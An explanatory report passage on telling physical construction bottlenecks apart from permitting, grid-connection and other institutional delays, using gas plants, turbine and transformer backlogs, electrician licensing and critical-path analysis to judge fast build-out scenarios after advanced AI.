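# Separating physical bottlenecks from permitting, grid-connection and other institutional delays

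## How large projects get built, and what can delay them

Power plants, factories and data centres take years to finish, and construction takes up only part of that time. A developer first has to find a site and secure permits, equipment and a grid connection, and engineers have to test the finished project before anyone can rely on it. Some of the time goes to physical steps, some to waiting for overbooked factories and crews, and some to procedures that laws and public agencies impose.

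Many scenarios of life after advanced AI, including the 2025 story *AI 2027*, describe large projects being built far faster than they are today. If a power plant is finished in one year instead of six, readers checking the scenario need to know whether machines got faster or a government dropped a requirement. Checking a claim about machines takes engineering data, while a claim about governments calls for a judgement about law and politics. An author can easily switch from one claim to the other without noticing.

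### The life of a gas power plant

A large gas plant that sells power to the grid is a useful example because the technology is old and the steps are well known. Most large gas plants are combined-cycle plants, in which a gas turbine drives a generator and the heat of its exhaust raises steam for a second turbine. *Natural Gas Generators*, an open textbook chapter, puts the time from concept to operation at 6 to 10 years in today's market. For other technologies, Gorgian, in the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) brief *Delivering the Energy Transition*, gives two to three years for battery storage and more than ten for a large nuclear reactor.

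| Step | Who controls it | What can run alongside it |
|---|---|---|
| Site choice and feasibility | Developer, landowners | First talks with turbine makers and the grid operator |
| Environmental review | A federal agency, if the project needs a federal decision | Permit applications, grid study, early design |
| Air, water and land-use permits | Mostly state and local agencies | Environmental review, grid study, turbine manufacture |
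| Grid study and connection | Grid operator and the owner of the lines | Permits, turbine manufacture, much of construction |
| Turbine and transformer order | Manufacturers | Almost everything before installation |
| Gas pipeline | Pipeline company, with federal approval for interstate lines | Construction of the plant |
| Construction | Developer's contractors | Pipeline and grid works |
| Commissioning (testing and start-up) | Contractors, equipment makers, grid operator | Very little: it needs the plant, the gas and a live grid connection |

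The Cumberland Gas Plant in Tennessee shows how long these steps can take. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a utility owned by the US federal government, owns the plant, which stands on land TVA already held beside an old coal plant. According to TVA's *Cumberland Reservation Operations* (2026), the utility began asking the public on May 11, 2021 what its environmental review should cover. It released a draft in April 2022 and the final study that December, and decided to build on January 10, 2023. A separate company put the 32-mile pipeline that supplies the plant into service on May 26, 2026, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *KM Reports TGP Cumberland Project Gas Pipe in TN Now Online* (2026). By July the 1,450-megawatt plant was in testing, with full operation due by the end of the year, according to WHOP's *TVA Cumberland Gas Plant growth helping keep up with regional demand*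 (2026).

That makes about five and a half years, of which the review took twenty months. If Congress had exempted the plant from review, the project would still have taken nearly four years, assuming the later steps ran at the same pace.

TVA had to do the review because it is a federal body. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major decisions before making them. A private company building on private land may not need such a study unless the project depends on federal money, land or approval, but it still needs permits. Finishing a review does not supply those permits. In TVA's *Allen Aeroderivative Combustion Turbine Project* (2025), which concerns a smaller gas plant in Memphis, the utility had completed its review and made its decision but would not start construction until it had the necessary permits. *Natural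 Gas Generators* gives 3 to 12 months as typical for permits and approvals, though some take much longer. The White House's *AI Assessment* (2025) put permits for sites near federally protected wetlands at a year and a half to two years, and full environmental impact statements at about four years on average.

Unlike TVA, which runs its own transmission lines, a private developer must apply to the grid operator and join the interconnection queue, the list of projects waiting for study and connection. Engineers then simulate the grid with the new plant attached to see whether its output could overload a line or exceed what a circuit breaker can safely interrupt. If so, the plant must wait for network upgrades, meaning new lines, transformers or breakers. For projects finished in 2023, the median time from request to operation was five years, which includes construction as well as study.

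Developers used to plan a project, apply for permits and then order the turbine. The engineering contractor Burns & McDonnell reports in *Understanding the New Realities of Gas Project Development* that deposits on turbines and places in the grid queue now come before permits, and sometimes before the developer has fully defined the project. Delivery dates often determine the schedule more than engineering or construction work does. The firm sells these services and gains from early commitments, but others also report long waits. Noble, EPRI's manager for gas turbine research, writes in *5-year waits and rising costs* that large turbines take more than five years from order to delivery. Transformers can be nearly as slow. In Norton Rose Fulbright's *The Shift Back to Gas*, a discussion among practitioners, one buyer of high-voltage units reported a wait of about 48 months, while another speaker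 had last seen 18 months quoted.

Once the site is ready and the equipment is on its way, the physical work is fairly short. *Natural Gas Generators* gives 18 to 36 months for building a combined-cycle plant. Commissioning usually adds two to four months, though complex plants can need up to six. During commissioning, crews inspect and calibrate the fuel system, pressure-test the pipework, check the control logic, match the generator to the grid's frequency and measure emissions.

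Whether two steps can overlap depends partly on engineering and partly on law. A turbine must arrive before it can be tested, which is a physical limit. Concrete foundations have no smokestack emissions, but US air law still restricts how much a developer may build before receiving an air permit. Under the New Source Review programme, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) requires major new sources of air pollution to hold a permit before construction begins. In May 2026 EPA proposed letting developers put in foundations, concrete pads and utility lines before they receive the permit, as Jenner & Block's *EPA Proposes New Definition of “Begin Actual Construction” for NSR Permitting* (2026) explains. The change would let some crews start sooner but would not speed up their work.

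Overlap also carries legal risk. TVA is building a $2.5 billion gas plant at Kingston, another coal site. In September 2026, a federal court ruled that the utility had committed billions of dollars to gas infrastructure there years before it formally decided to build, according to Eggers (2026), in *TVA broke law in building Kingston gas plant, court ruling finds*. The court found that the environmental review had therefore come too late to inform the decision. The following month, an appeals court rejected the judge's reasoning and let construction continue, as reported in Marcellus Drilling News' *Ridgeline Nears Startup; Court Shreds Ruling Against TVA Gas Plant* (2026). The plant's legal basis had been in doubt for several weeks, two years into the lawsuit and with the 122-mile pipeline almost finished.

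### Terms for sorting the delays

A family adding a kitchen to its house runs into most of the same kinds of delay as a utility building a power plant.

*Process time* is the time a physical step needs regardless of money or permission. For example, the concrete slab under a new kitchen has to gain strength before anyone builds on it, and faster approvals don't shorten that wait. A builder can shorten process time only by changing the process, such as by choosing a faster-setting mix.

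*Capacity backlog* is waiting time that exists because factories or skilled crews cannot yet meet demand. If a joiner who makes kitchen cupboards has orders until autumn, the wait shrinks when a second joiner opens a workshop. On a larger scale, the gas turbine manufacturer GE Vernova had 116 gigawatts of turbines on order or reserved in July 2026 and was taking reservations for 2031 (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). The company expected to reach an output of 20 gigawatts a year in the third quarter of 2026 and aimed for 30 by 2030 (Turbomachinery Magazine, 2026). This backlog would take almost six years to build at the lower rate and less than four at the higher rate.

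Paying more speeds up delivery for an individual buyer more than for buyers as a whole. An executive at Siemens Energy, a rival manufacturer, told S&P Global that customers were willing to pay extra for faster delivery. In the short run, a buyer who pays to move up the queue pushes another buyer back, so one very fast project is weak evidence that a country could build a thousand at that speed. Adding factories also takes time. Noble says the constraint is castings, factory space, assembly and skilled labour, not turbine technology, and warns that bringing in new suppliers too quickly can shorten the life of the parts.

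*Institutional delay* is the time that permits, reviews, queues, lawsuits or labour rules add to a project. For example, a family whose drawings are ready and whose builder is free must still wait three weeks for the planning committee to meet.

A *hazard rule* is a legal or technical requirement that exists because of a physical danger. For example, an inspector has to test a new gas pipe before anyone lights the stove. Skipping the test saves a morning but doesn't fix a leak. Much of the grid study falls into this category. Although it looks like paperwork on a schedule, it exists because an overloaded line can fail.

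A *waiver* is a government decision to suspend, shorten or override a rule for a project, a zone or a period. For example, a town might let residents rebuild storm-damaged roofs without a permit for six months. A waiver removes the institutional delay but not any danger the rule was meant to control.

The *critical path* is the longest chain of dependent steps in a project, and it sets the finishing date. The family can pick its tiles while the slab hardens, so picking them faster does not finish the kitchen any sooner. Likewise, a four-year environmental study and a two-year wetland permit take four years in total if the developer pursues them side by side, which companies can generally do, according to the White House assessment. In that case, abolishing the wetland permit would save no time.

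Real projects suffer from several of these delays together. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of thirteen US states and the District of Columbia, keeps a tally of why developers ask to move the milestones in their grid-connection agreements. Between 2023 and October 2025 it received 330 such requests, for which Embert (2025), in *Construction Metrics*, lists 343 causes, presumably because some requests had more than one. Permitting was the most common specific cause, with 101. Late materials accounted for 78, most of them on the developer's side, and other problems with the grid owner's work for 67. The remaining 97 included land ownership, equipment faults and slow construction. The tally does not measure the length of delays, so it cannot show which cause added the most time. Permitting made up less than a third of the causes, which suggests that it is a significant obstacle but not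 the only one.

### Why the distinction matters for forecasts

Better AI could shorten the engineering steps directly by drafting and checking designs, scheduling crews, finding faults during commissioning and running the robots that pour concrete and weld. It could also help shrink capacity backlogs by speeding up the construction of turbine factories, although those factories would still take time to build.

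The same tools would shorten some institutional delays without any change in the law. In the Cumberland review, the two public comment periods lasted 30 and 45 days, together about an eighth of the twenty months. Much of the rest was study and drafting, including sorting 830 comments into about 116 groups and answering each group. Software can do a good deal of that work. It cannot shorten a comment period that the law fixes, make an official willing to sign, or stop opponents from suing, and it might help opponents sue faster.

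Whether a government waives its rules is a political choice, so its likelihood has to be estimated separately from that of the technology. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60 per cent chance that AI and robotics will be able to build plants at some very high speed by a given year, and a 30 per cent chance that, if they can, the government will waive the rules that would otherwise hold them back. The chance of the fast build-out is then 18 per cent, but readers of a scenario that describes only the machines can easily take it to be 60. The 30 per cent needs its own argument, because the technology's arrival could change the government's willingness to waive rules. A government that sees a rival racing ahead may waive more than it would today, while one whose voters have turned against data centres may waive less.

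Waivers can also cause harm. Dropping an air permit may worsen the neighbours' air, which using a faster crane would not. A forecast that counts the months a waiver saves should also count the harm it causes, including any accident or lawsuit that slows the next project.

The benefit of faster construction also depends on which constraint is holding a project up. Allianz's *Thinking fast, building slow*, a May 2026 analysis of American data centres, puts construction time at under two years and the wait for a grid connection at up to seven years in congested markets such as Northern Virginia. Robots that halved construction time there might not let a data centre open any sooner, unless the site generated its own power.

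Even with every permit waived, a turbine already on site and a live grid connection, a combined-cycle gas plant would take about 20 months by the shortest times in *Natural Gas Generators*, with 18 months for construction and two for commissioning. A simpler gas plant without the steam turbine would take about 14 months. Waivers alone therefore can't get either plant running within a year, and anyone who describes one being built that fast should be able to explain what speeds up the physical work.

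## Deciding whether a delay is physical or institutional

On a project schedule, a five-year wait for a turbine looks the same as a five-year wait for a permit. Four tests help distinguish physical delays from institutional ones. They work best on a single step, such as waiting for a transformer, because a whole project usually involves several kinds of delay. The rule test comes first because it shows how much a waiver could shorten the wait, and the other three show what else might shorten it.

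### The four tests

In the *rule test*, the analyst works out the earliest date a step could finish if the rule were removed tomorrow. The wait is institutional if that date is earlier than the one expected under the rule; otherwise, the rule isn't causing the delay. The test can mislead when the rule protects against a hazard, because finishing earlier would leave the danger in place. It also overstates the time saved when the rule requires an inspection that lenders or insurers would insist on anyway.

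The *money test* is whether ten times the money would shorten the step. It needs separate answers for a single buyer and for all buyers together, because a single buyer who pays more may only push others back in the queue. If more money would shorten the wait for everyone once new factories open or new crews finish training, the delay is a capacity backlog. If it would shorten the wait for nobody, the cause is either process time or a law that money can't change. The usual mistake is to forget that a factory funded today may deliver nothing for three years.

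In the *country test*, the analyst looks for another country that has done the step faster with the same technology, then finds out how. A different law suggests institutional delay, while spare factories or larger crews suggest a backlog. If no country has been faster, process time becomes more likely, but the cause could still be a backlog, because countries that all buy from the same few factories wait equally long. A faster country may also have skipped a precaution, and any resulting accidents won't appear in its construction records.

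The *thinking test* is whether a step would take less time with unlimited skilled thinking labour, such as a thousand excellent engineers, planners and lawyers who never sleep but can't do physical work and have no authority to sign anything. Advanced AI without robots offers roughly this. Where such labour would help, AI could save time without any political decision. The test is too optimistic when the best idea is a new process, because somebody then has to build it and try it out.

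| Class of delay | Rule vanishes | Ten times the money | Faster abroad? | Unlimited thinking labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process time | Same date | No help | Only with a different process | Helps only by finding another process |
| Capacity backlog | Same date | Helps one buyer now, all buyers later | Yes, where suppliers have spare capacity | Gets more out of existing factories |
| Institutional delay | Earlier date | Little help | Yes, under different law | Shortens paperwork, but not fixed waits |
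| Hazard rule | Earlier date, same danger | Pays for more testers and equipment | Perhaps, with other safeguards or more accidents | Speeds up analysis, but not physical tests |

Many real delays match none of these rows exactly. The analyst then has to split the step into parts.

### Gas turbines

GE Vernova has the best-known backlog in the power industry, with 116 gigawatts of gas turbines in its queue and yearly output of about 20. In May 2025 the company had 29 gigawatts on order and another 21 reserved, according to Axios' *AI isn't only driver of gas turbine demand, GE Vernova exec says*. By July 2026 the queue had more than doubled, to 53 on order and 63 reserved, according to Power Magazine's *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market* (2026). The company plans to reach 24 gigawatts a year in 2028, as a step toward its 2030 target. The firm orders alone would take a little under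 three years to fill at the current rate, so the length of the queue depends heavily on how many reservations turn into orders.

By the rule test, the wait for a turbine is clearly a physical delay. Once the order is signed, delivery doesn't depend on a permit, so abolishing every permit in the country would not get the turbine delivered sooner. It might even lengthen the queue, because more projects would be ready to order. Permits for new factories don't seem to be the main obstacle either, since Turbomachinery Magazine reports that GE Vernova is installing most of its new machinery in existing plants.

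Some of the wait for a turbine is physical. The hardest parts to make are the blades nearest the flame, where the gas can be hotter than the melting point of the metal. Ordinary cast metal consists of many small crystals, and cracks tend to start at the boundaries between them, so makers grow each of the most exposed blades as a single crystal. *On the Fabrication of Metallic Single Crystal Turbine Blades* (Angel and Basak, 2020) describes the steps for aircraft engines. Workers form a wax model around a ceramic core, dip it repeatedly in ceramic slurry to build a shell, and melt the wax out. They fill the shell with molten alloy and draw it out of the furnace at a few millimetres a minute, slowly enough for the crystal to grow steadily. They then heat-treat the blade for about 22 hours and add a heat-resistant coating.

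The largest blades in power-station turbines are about 45 centimetres long, according to Langston's *A Singular Sensation*. Drawing a blade of that length at three millimetres a minute would take two and a half hours, and heat treatment brings the total furnace time to about a day. Yet Angel and Basak give 60 to 90 weeks for a set of 40 blades. Shell-building, machining, coating, inspection, repeated trial castings and handwork account for some of the difference. The crystal's growth rate is a physical limit, but it explains very little of a wait of more than a year, and a second furnace can grow a second batch at the same time.

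A gas turbine's rotor, the heavy shaft that carries the blades, is forged from a huge piece of hot metal, and few sites in the world can forge pieces that large. Two EPRI specialists interviewed in Power Magazine's *Gas Turbine Supply Chain Bottlenecks Could Reshape the Generation Mix* named rotor forgings and hot-section blades as the main bottlenecks. Some manufacturers have shipped large turbines without rotors or blades and installed those parts on site later so that construction could continue. Signing up another forge may not help much, because many forges already supply several turbine makers. New blade suppliers also have to prove their parts through testing, and rushing it is risky because faults often appear only after a part enters service.

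Lead times from just after the pandemic give a better estimate of process time. Javier Cavada of Mitsubishi Power said they were two years then and have since grown to five or more, in S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026). Casting and forging have not become three years slower since then, so physical work and ordinary factory scheduling can explain at most about two of the five years, and the rest is backlog.

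Higher prices have not yet cleared the gas turbine backlog. In April 2026 the consultancy Wood Mackenzie projected that turbine prices would reach $600 per kilowatt by the end of 2027, almost three times the 2019 level, according to Utility Dive. Waiting times rose along with prices because demand grew faster than supply. More spending does eventually add capacity. GE Vernova began hiring and training workers about a year before it raised output from 15 to 20 gigawatts, and the castings and forgings for its 2028 increase are due to arrive in 2027. BloombergNEF's *Global Gas Turbine Manufacturing Outlook* forecasts that world capacity will grow by more than half, to 102 gigawatts a year by 2030. Luckow (2026), in *Global gas turbine demand enters new growth cycle*, puts the increase at only about 30 per cent.

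Manufacturers could expand faster than this but have reasons not to. In the early 2000s power companies rushed to buy turbines, then cancelled orders and left the makers with unsold stock, empty factory space and laid-off staff. Executives told McDonnell (2025), in *Big gas turbine manufacturers aren’t ready to bet on the AI boom*, that this experience still shaped their decisions. Bill Newsom of Mitsubishi Power Americas expected technology companies to order turbines they would never need to hold a place in the queue. Forecasts differ enough to justify some caution. Siemens Energy sees a market of 110 to 120 gigawatts a year, while Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, Mitsubishi Power's parent, expects demand to average about 70 gigawatts a year over the next five years, according to Power Magazine. The two companies may not count the same machines. But if BloombergNEF is right about capacity,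 there would still be a shortage in 2030 under the Siemens forecast, while almost a third of the world's turbine-making capacity would go unused under Mitsubishi's.

Manufacturers also profit from scarcity. Siemens Energy's chief executive told investors in August 2026 that the company would "prioritize value over volume", and its new orders carry higher margins than its old ones. Newsom suggested that long-term supply contracts would help manufacturers get shareholders to approve expansion. Something similar has begun to happen, as customers' down payments are funding GE Vernova's latest expansion.

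SpaceX, a very rich buyer, is hiring for its own blade foundry in Texas to get around the queue for gas turbines. Elon Musk has said the foundry could bring new turbines online up to 18 months sooner. Manufacturing Today's *Why SpaceX is moving into gas turbine manufacturing* notes that nobody has independently proven the claim and that consistent high-volume production can take years. If the foundry works, it would be good evidence that money can relieve the bottleneck, though only after a delay.

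The country test is easy to misread for gas turbines. GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi have taken about 90 per cent of orders for heavy-duty turbines since 2015, according to Argus Media, and the existing gas plants in Vietnam and the Philippines use only their turbines. Buyers there face the same queue as buyers in Texas, whatever their permitting laws. Buyers who have found faster delivery have done so by going to suppliers with spare factory capacity, and sometimes by accepting a smaller machine. In July 2026, Italy's Ansaldo Energia announced an order for eight mid-sized turbines for a Texas project, and it plans to start delivering them in 2027. South Korea's Doosan has booked 1.9 gigawatts of turbines for Musk's AI company xAI, according to SemiAnalysis.

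Thinking labour would help turbine factories more than one might expect. Mitsubishi's main turbine works used to assemble machines in the sequence customers ordered them, which meant constant changes between models. It now plans to build five to ten of the same model in a row. This change is one of more than 1,000 staff proposals that the company expects will together raise shipments by at least 30 per cent by fiscal 2028. Siemens Energy is less hopeful. Beyond its announced expansion, it expects productivity measures, robots and AI to yield perhaps one or two extra turbines. The gains have been larger in development work. *Computer model for optimizing the design of cast gas turbine components* (Newnham, 1997) reported that simulation had cut the development of a casting from months to weeks.

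The five-year wait is therefore mostly a backlog, and part of that backlog exists because manufacturers have chosen not to risk building too much. Since the delay is neither purely physical nor caused by red tape, a waiver would not shorten it. A government could shorten it by guaranteeing to buy turbines for many years, which is also a political decision, but one about spending. A scenario in which large turbines suddenly arrive within a year of ordering must have the extra foundries and forges open first.

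### Large power transformers

A large power transformer changes the voltage between a power plant or data centre and the high-voltage grid. Workers stack thin sheets of electrical steel, which wastes little energy when its magnetism reverses, into a core and fit insulated copper windings around it. They dry the assembly in a heated vacuum chamber, because damp insulation can break down under high voltage. They then fill the tank with oil, let the oil settle and test the unit above its operating voltage. Drying and settling usually take days or weeks.

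Transformer lead times are far longer than the time needed to build one, with one buyer reporting a wait of up to four years in Norton Rose Fulbright's discussion. Power Magazine's *Cracking the Power Supply Chain Code* also describes multi-year waits for high-voltage switchgear and transmission cables. Foley & Lardner's *The Great Power Up* recounts that transformer waits grew from months to years. As with turbines, if factories once delivered the machine in months, building it can't take years.

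Removing a construction permit requirement would not make a transformer available any sooner, but relaxing trade rules might. If a government bars or heavily taxes equipment from a country whose factories have free slots, some of the apparent backlog is institutional. The country test is the most likely to reveal this. The analyst should check where the fastest supplier is and whether the buyer may lawfully use it.

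Spending more can increase the total supply of equipment only as fast as factories and their suppliers can expand. Siemens Energy plans to expand its transformer capacity by 50 per cent by 2030 (Penrod, 2026, *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*). New winding halls are of little use without enough electrical steel and copper, which other industries also want. S&P Global reports that the consultancy CRA regards mining output, and the pace at which new supply can open, as the ultimate limit on copper.

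Thinking labour could do more here than it first appears, because utilities often order large transformers to their own specifications. If engineers agreed on a few standard designs, factories could build in series, as Mitsubishi plans to do with turbines. Utilities could also share spares. The difficulty is that dozens of companies would have to accept the same design, and extra engineering work could not force them to.

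### Licensed electricians

Even when equipment arrives on time, electricians still have to connect it. Many US states require about 8,000 hours of supervised work, or roughly four years, before an electrician can qualify for a journeyman's licence, which allows work without constant supervision. Trainees need some of that time to learn the work, and the rest is only a legal requirement. The rule test separates the two only if the analyst asks who would be available the morning after the requirement was lifted.

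If the licensing rules disappeared overnight, experienced electricians whose out-of-state licences the local authorities don't recognise could start work at once, so their delay is institutional. Someone who had never wired a building would still need time to learn to do it safely. For that person the licence is a hazard rule, since a badly made joint can overheat and start a fire, though the required hours may exceed what a quick learner needs.

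A data-centre developer who doubles wages will probably fill its vacancies, largely by drawing electricians away from housing and other projects. Higher pay increases the national supply of electricians when new apprentices finish training, and experienced workers have to supervise them until then. Union and wage rules also affect supply, but they are a separate question from who can do the work. German electrician apprenticeships last three and a half years, not much less than the American norm. This suggests that the skill takes years to learn by present methods, although established workers in both countries also gain from keeping entry slow.

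AI could plan cable routes, catch mistakes in drawings and move more wiring into factories, where workers can assemble and test it before delivery. Each change would reduce the licensed hours a project needs. If robots could eventually do the wiring as safely as a person, training time would no longer cause delay, and the only remaining cause would be a law requiring a licensed human. Whether a delay is physical or institutional can therefore change during a scenario, so the analyst should rerun the tests for the year each event occurs.

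### Common delays, sorted

The table applies the tests to delays that often appear in large projects. Where a delay mixes two classes, the larger part comes first.

| Delay | Class | What would remove or shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete gaining strength | Process time | A faster-setting mix or a different design |
| Growing and heat-treating one turbine blade | Process time | A new casting process, after trials |
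| Large gas turbine on order | Capacity backlog, then process time | More foundries and forges, long-term purchase guarantees, or a smaller turbine |
| Large transformer on order | Capacity backlog, with some institutional delay where trade rules exclude suppliers | More factories and electrical steel, standard designs, or open imports |
| Copper shortage | Capacity backlog, with institutional delay where mines await permits | New mines, recycling, or designs that use less copper |
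| Too few licensed electricians | Capacity backlog and hazard rule, with some institutional delay | Recognition of other states' licences now, and more apprentices or factory-made wiring later |
| Environmental review | Institutional delay | An exemption or a shorter legal process; AI can speed up the drafting |
| Fixed public comment period | Institutional delay | A change in the law |
| Air permit before construction | Institutional delay and hazard rule | Faster decisions, or cleaner equipment that qualifies for a simpler permit |
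| Grid connection study | Hazard rule, with institutional delay while the project waits its turn | Faster simulation and more staff; skipping the study leaves the risk of overload |
| Lawsuit against a permit | Institutional delay | Court deadlines, limits on who can sue, or a settlement |

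## Taking a project timeline apart

Even when a delay is institutional, the developer may have been waiting for something else at the same time. To find out how much sooner the project would have opened without the delay, the analyst has to rebuild the schedule without it.

Construction lawyers take project timelines apart when a building is late and the client and contractor disagree about who should pay. The Society of Construction Law's *Delay and Disruption Protocol* (2017), a standard British guide, describes six methods. The most useful here is the "but-for" method, in which the analyst takes the actual schedule, removes a delay and works out when the project would have finished.

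### The procedure

The analyst starts by listing every step in the project with its start and end dates, because durations alone don't show which steps overlapped. The list should also cover steps that don't appear in permitting records. The American Public Power Association notes that power projects need agreements with landowners, power buyers, equipment suppliers and lenders, and any of these can delay the work.

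The analyst next draws an arrow from each step to every step that could not start without it. An arrow should mean that engineering, a contract or the law required that order. If a developer ordered its turbine a week after receiving an air permit, the lender may have insisted on the permit first, or the timing may be a coincidence. According to *Common Barriers to a Valid Critical Path*, guidance from the US Government Accountability Office, missing links and artificial fixed dates can make a step look critical when it isn't. Few projects leave a schedule with reliable arrows, so the analyst usually has to add them, and two careful analysts can get different answers from the same dates.

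The analyst can then find the critical path. Each step starts when the last of the steps it depends on has finished, so the analyst works forward through the arrows to get the opening date, then traces back through the steps that set it. Steps off this path have *float*, the time they can slip without delaying the opening. The critical path can change during a long project, so analysts in construction disputes often divide the schedule into monthly slices and look for the critical path in each one.

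Finally, the analyst sets one delay at a time to zero and recalculates the opening date. The time saved is the old date minus the new one. It is never more than the delay removed, because taking 18 months out of a step shortens the paths through that step by 18 months and leaves the others unchanged. It is often less, because another path becomes the longest. The Society of Construction Law lists this as a limitation of the but-for method, and the remedy is to repeat the calculation with groups of delays set to zero together.

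Some delays cause others. If a land lease expires during a long grid study and the developer spends four months renegotiating it, the analyst should remove those four months along with the study.

### A gas plant with three paths

Suppose a developer begins work on a grid-connected gas plant at month 0. Three paths start together, and the plant opens when all three are complete. The figures are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

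- Path A is a grid study of 36 months, followed by 24 months of network upgrades.
- Path B is a 48-month wait for the turbine, followed by 12 months of installation.
- Path C is 18 months of permits, followed by 24 months of site works.

The opening month is the largest of the three totals: max(36 + 24, 48 + 12, 18 + 24) = max(60, 60, 42) = 60. Paths A and B are both critical, while Path C has 18 months of float.

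| Change | Path A | Path B | Path C | Plant opens | Months saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 60 | 42 | 60 | 0 |
| No grid study | 24 | 60 | 42 | 60 | 0 |
| No permits | 60 | 60 | 24 | 60 | 0 |
| No grid study or permits | 24 | 60 | 24 | 60 | 0 |
| Turbine in 12 months | 60 | 24 | 42 | 60 | 0 |
| Turbine in 12 months, no permits | 60 | 24 | 24 | 60 | 0 |
| Turbine in 12 months, no grid study | 24 | 24 | 42 | 42 | 18 |
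| Turbine in 12 months, no grid study or permits | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 36 |

Waiving the study and the permits saves no time, because the turbine still doesn't arrive until month 48. Cutting turbine delivery to 12 months also saves no time by itself, because the grid isn't ready until month 60. Making all three changes saves 36 months. Waiving the permits helps only if the study is also waived and turbine delivery is cut, in which case it saves 18 months.

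The result doesn't depend on Paths A and B taking exactly the same time. If the turbine took 44 months instead of 48, waiving the study and permits would save four months, faster turbine delivery alone would still save nothing, and doing both would still save 36 months.

New York's grid operator, NYISO, reports something similar in real projects. More than 100 clean energy projects have completed its grid-connection process since 2019, but only 14 of them were under construction in June 2026 (*What's Delaying the Completion of Energy Projects in New York?*, 2026). NYISO runs that process, so it has an interest in pointing to other causes. Even so, completing the process evidently wasn't enough to get most of these projects under way.

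The 36 months is an upper limit, partly because engineers can't design network upgrades without studying the grid, so a safe waiver would shorten the study rather than abolish it. *An Empirical Analysis of the Interconnection Queue* (Johnston, Liu and Yang, 2026) examined 4,174 requests to connect to the PJM grid between 2008 and 2020. PJM's official timetable allowed 13 months for three successive studies (three, four and six months), but the median wait for the third study alone was 15 months. If a reform cut the study in the example to 13 months, the plant would open at month 37 and the joint saving would fall to 23 months.

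The other reason is that an arrow may be missing. If crews can't install the turbine until the site works are finished, a turbine that arrives at month 12 has to wait until month 24. The plant then opens at month 36, and the joint saving is 24 months. This dependency would have been easy to overlook in the original schedule, because the site works finished six months before the turbine arrived.

### Why the red-tape share has no single answer

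The share of a project's delay attributed to institutional causes can depend on the order in which delays are removed. In the example, removing the study and permits first saves nothing, while removing them after the turbine delay saves 36 months. The institutional share of the possible saving is therefore either zero or 100 per cent, and both calculations are correct.

How much time a waiver saves depends on what else has changed. If a government waives its rules while turbines still take 48 months to arrive, the plant opens no sooner. If new factories have already cut delivery to 12 months, the same waiver brings the opening forward by three years. Better manufacturing and waivers therefore make each other more valuable, and a scenario writer who assumes both can't credit the whole saving to manufacturing.

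Lawyers have argued over a version of this problem for years. In the Society of Construction Law's example, a contractor's own delay will push completion of a building from 21 January to 25 February. The client later orders a change that would by itself have delayed completion from 1 February to 14 February. On one view, both parties caused the delay in those two weeks, because either problem alone would have delayed completion. On the other view, only the contractor did, because the building was already going to be finished after 14 February. The society recommends the second view, which recent lower court decisions in England have followed, but it warns that an appeal court could disagree.

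The *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result, gives a single figure for each delay. The analyst calculates how much time removing a delay saves in every possible order of removal, then averages those savings. If the study and permits count as one delay and the turbine as another, there are two possible orders. Removing either delay saves nothing if it is removed first and 36 months if it is removed second, so each has a Shapley value of 18 months.

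An equal split is a reasonable way to share credit or a bill when neither side has a better claim. But in the example, waiving the rules saves either nothing or 36 months, not the 18 months that the split gives. The permits also take 18 months, but only by coincidence.

The split also depends on how the analyst groups the delays. If the study, the permits and the turbine count as three separate delays, averaging over the six possible orders gives 15 months for the study, 6 for the permits and 15 for the turbine. The institutional share, which is the study plus the permits, rises from 18 months to 21 for the same project.

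The rule also has different versions. *Sharing delay costs in stochastic projects* (Gonçalves-Dosantos, García-Jurado and Costa, 2024) considers two tasks that run side by side, have the same expected duration and overrun by the same amount. A version of the rule that uses only the expected durations splits the cost equally. The paper's own version uses the full range of durations that each task might have had, and assigns 68 per cent of the cost to the task whose duration was normally more predictable.

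An analyst informing a decision should report how much time a project would save by removing each delay alone, by removing it after the others, and by removing them all. Anyone who quotes a single percentage should at least say which delays they grouped together and in what order they assumed the delays were removed.

### Overlapping delays

The simplest error is to add up delays that happened at the same time. In the example, the waits for the grid study, the turbine and the permits add up to 102 months on a project that took 60. The mistake is easy to see here because the total is longer than the whole project, but it is harder to notice when each figure is a national average from a different agency. Recalculating the schedule from the start and end dates corrects it.

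Giving each project only one cause hides the overlap between causes. In 2000 the US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) asked its field offices why 89 road projects had spent at least five years in environmental review without a final decision. FHWA's *Reasons for EIS Project Delays* explains that one staff member then chose a single reason for each project, sometimes just the first one the office had listed. A road with no funding and fierce local opposition would therefore be counted under only one of those causes. Analysts should record every cause with its dates, then recalculate the timeline with the causes removed separately and together.

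Some overlap is deliberate. A contractor who knows that the turbine will be late may slow down the site works, because finishing them early gains nothing. The Society of Construction Law calls this *pacing*, and it makes the site works look like a second bottleneck. Developers waiting for a grid study may slow down their permit applications for the same reason. Typically, a paced step had no problem of its own but finished just before the late one. To correct for pacing, the analyst can use the step's usual duration on projects that weren't waiting for anything else, instead of its actual duration.

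### Projects that never finished

Published timelines often cover only completed projects. *Queued Up* (Rand, Manderlink and colleagues, 2025), a survey of US grid queues, found that the typical project completed in 2024 took 55 months from its grid request to commercial operation. Most requests never lead to a working plant, and the abandoned projects differ from the finished ones. Johnston and colleagues found that PJM projects with a high connection cost in their second interconnection study were 17 percentage points more likely to withdraw. The finished projects therefore probably needed less grid work than the average applicant, so their timelines are a poor guide to what a large build-out would face.

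Average times for successive stages are hard to compare when projects drop out between them. In PJM's *Transition Period Interconnection Studies Processing Time and Metrics* (2026), one group of applicants shrinks from 306 projects in the first phase of study to 216 in the second and 130 in the third. The average time for the main study falls from 183 days in the second phase to 152 in the third. That doesn't prove that PJM became faster, because the third average leaves out more than half of the original group and the work may differ between phases.

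The correction is to follow every project that applied in a given year, including those that withdrew or are still waiting. A *hazard model* does this by taking projects that have waited equally long and estimating the chance that an event, such as a study arriving, happens in the next quarter. Johnston and colleagues use one to measure how much a longer queue slows the studies.

The dates need checking too. *The U.S. Interconnection Queue System* (2026), which analyses 25,770 requests, found 257 withdrawn projects with a commercial operation date and 14 operating projects with a withdrawal date.

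### Applications filed early

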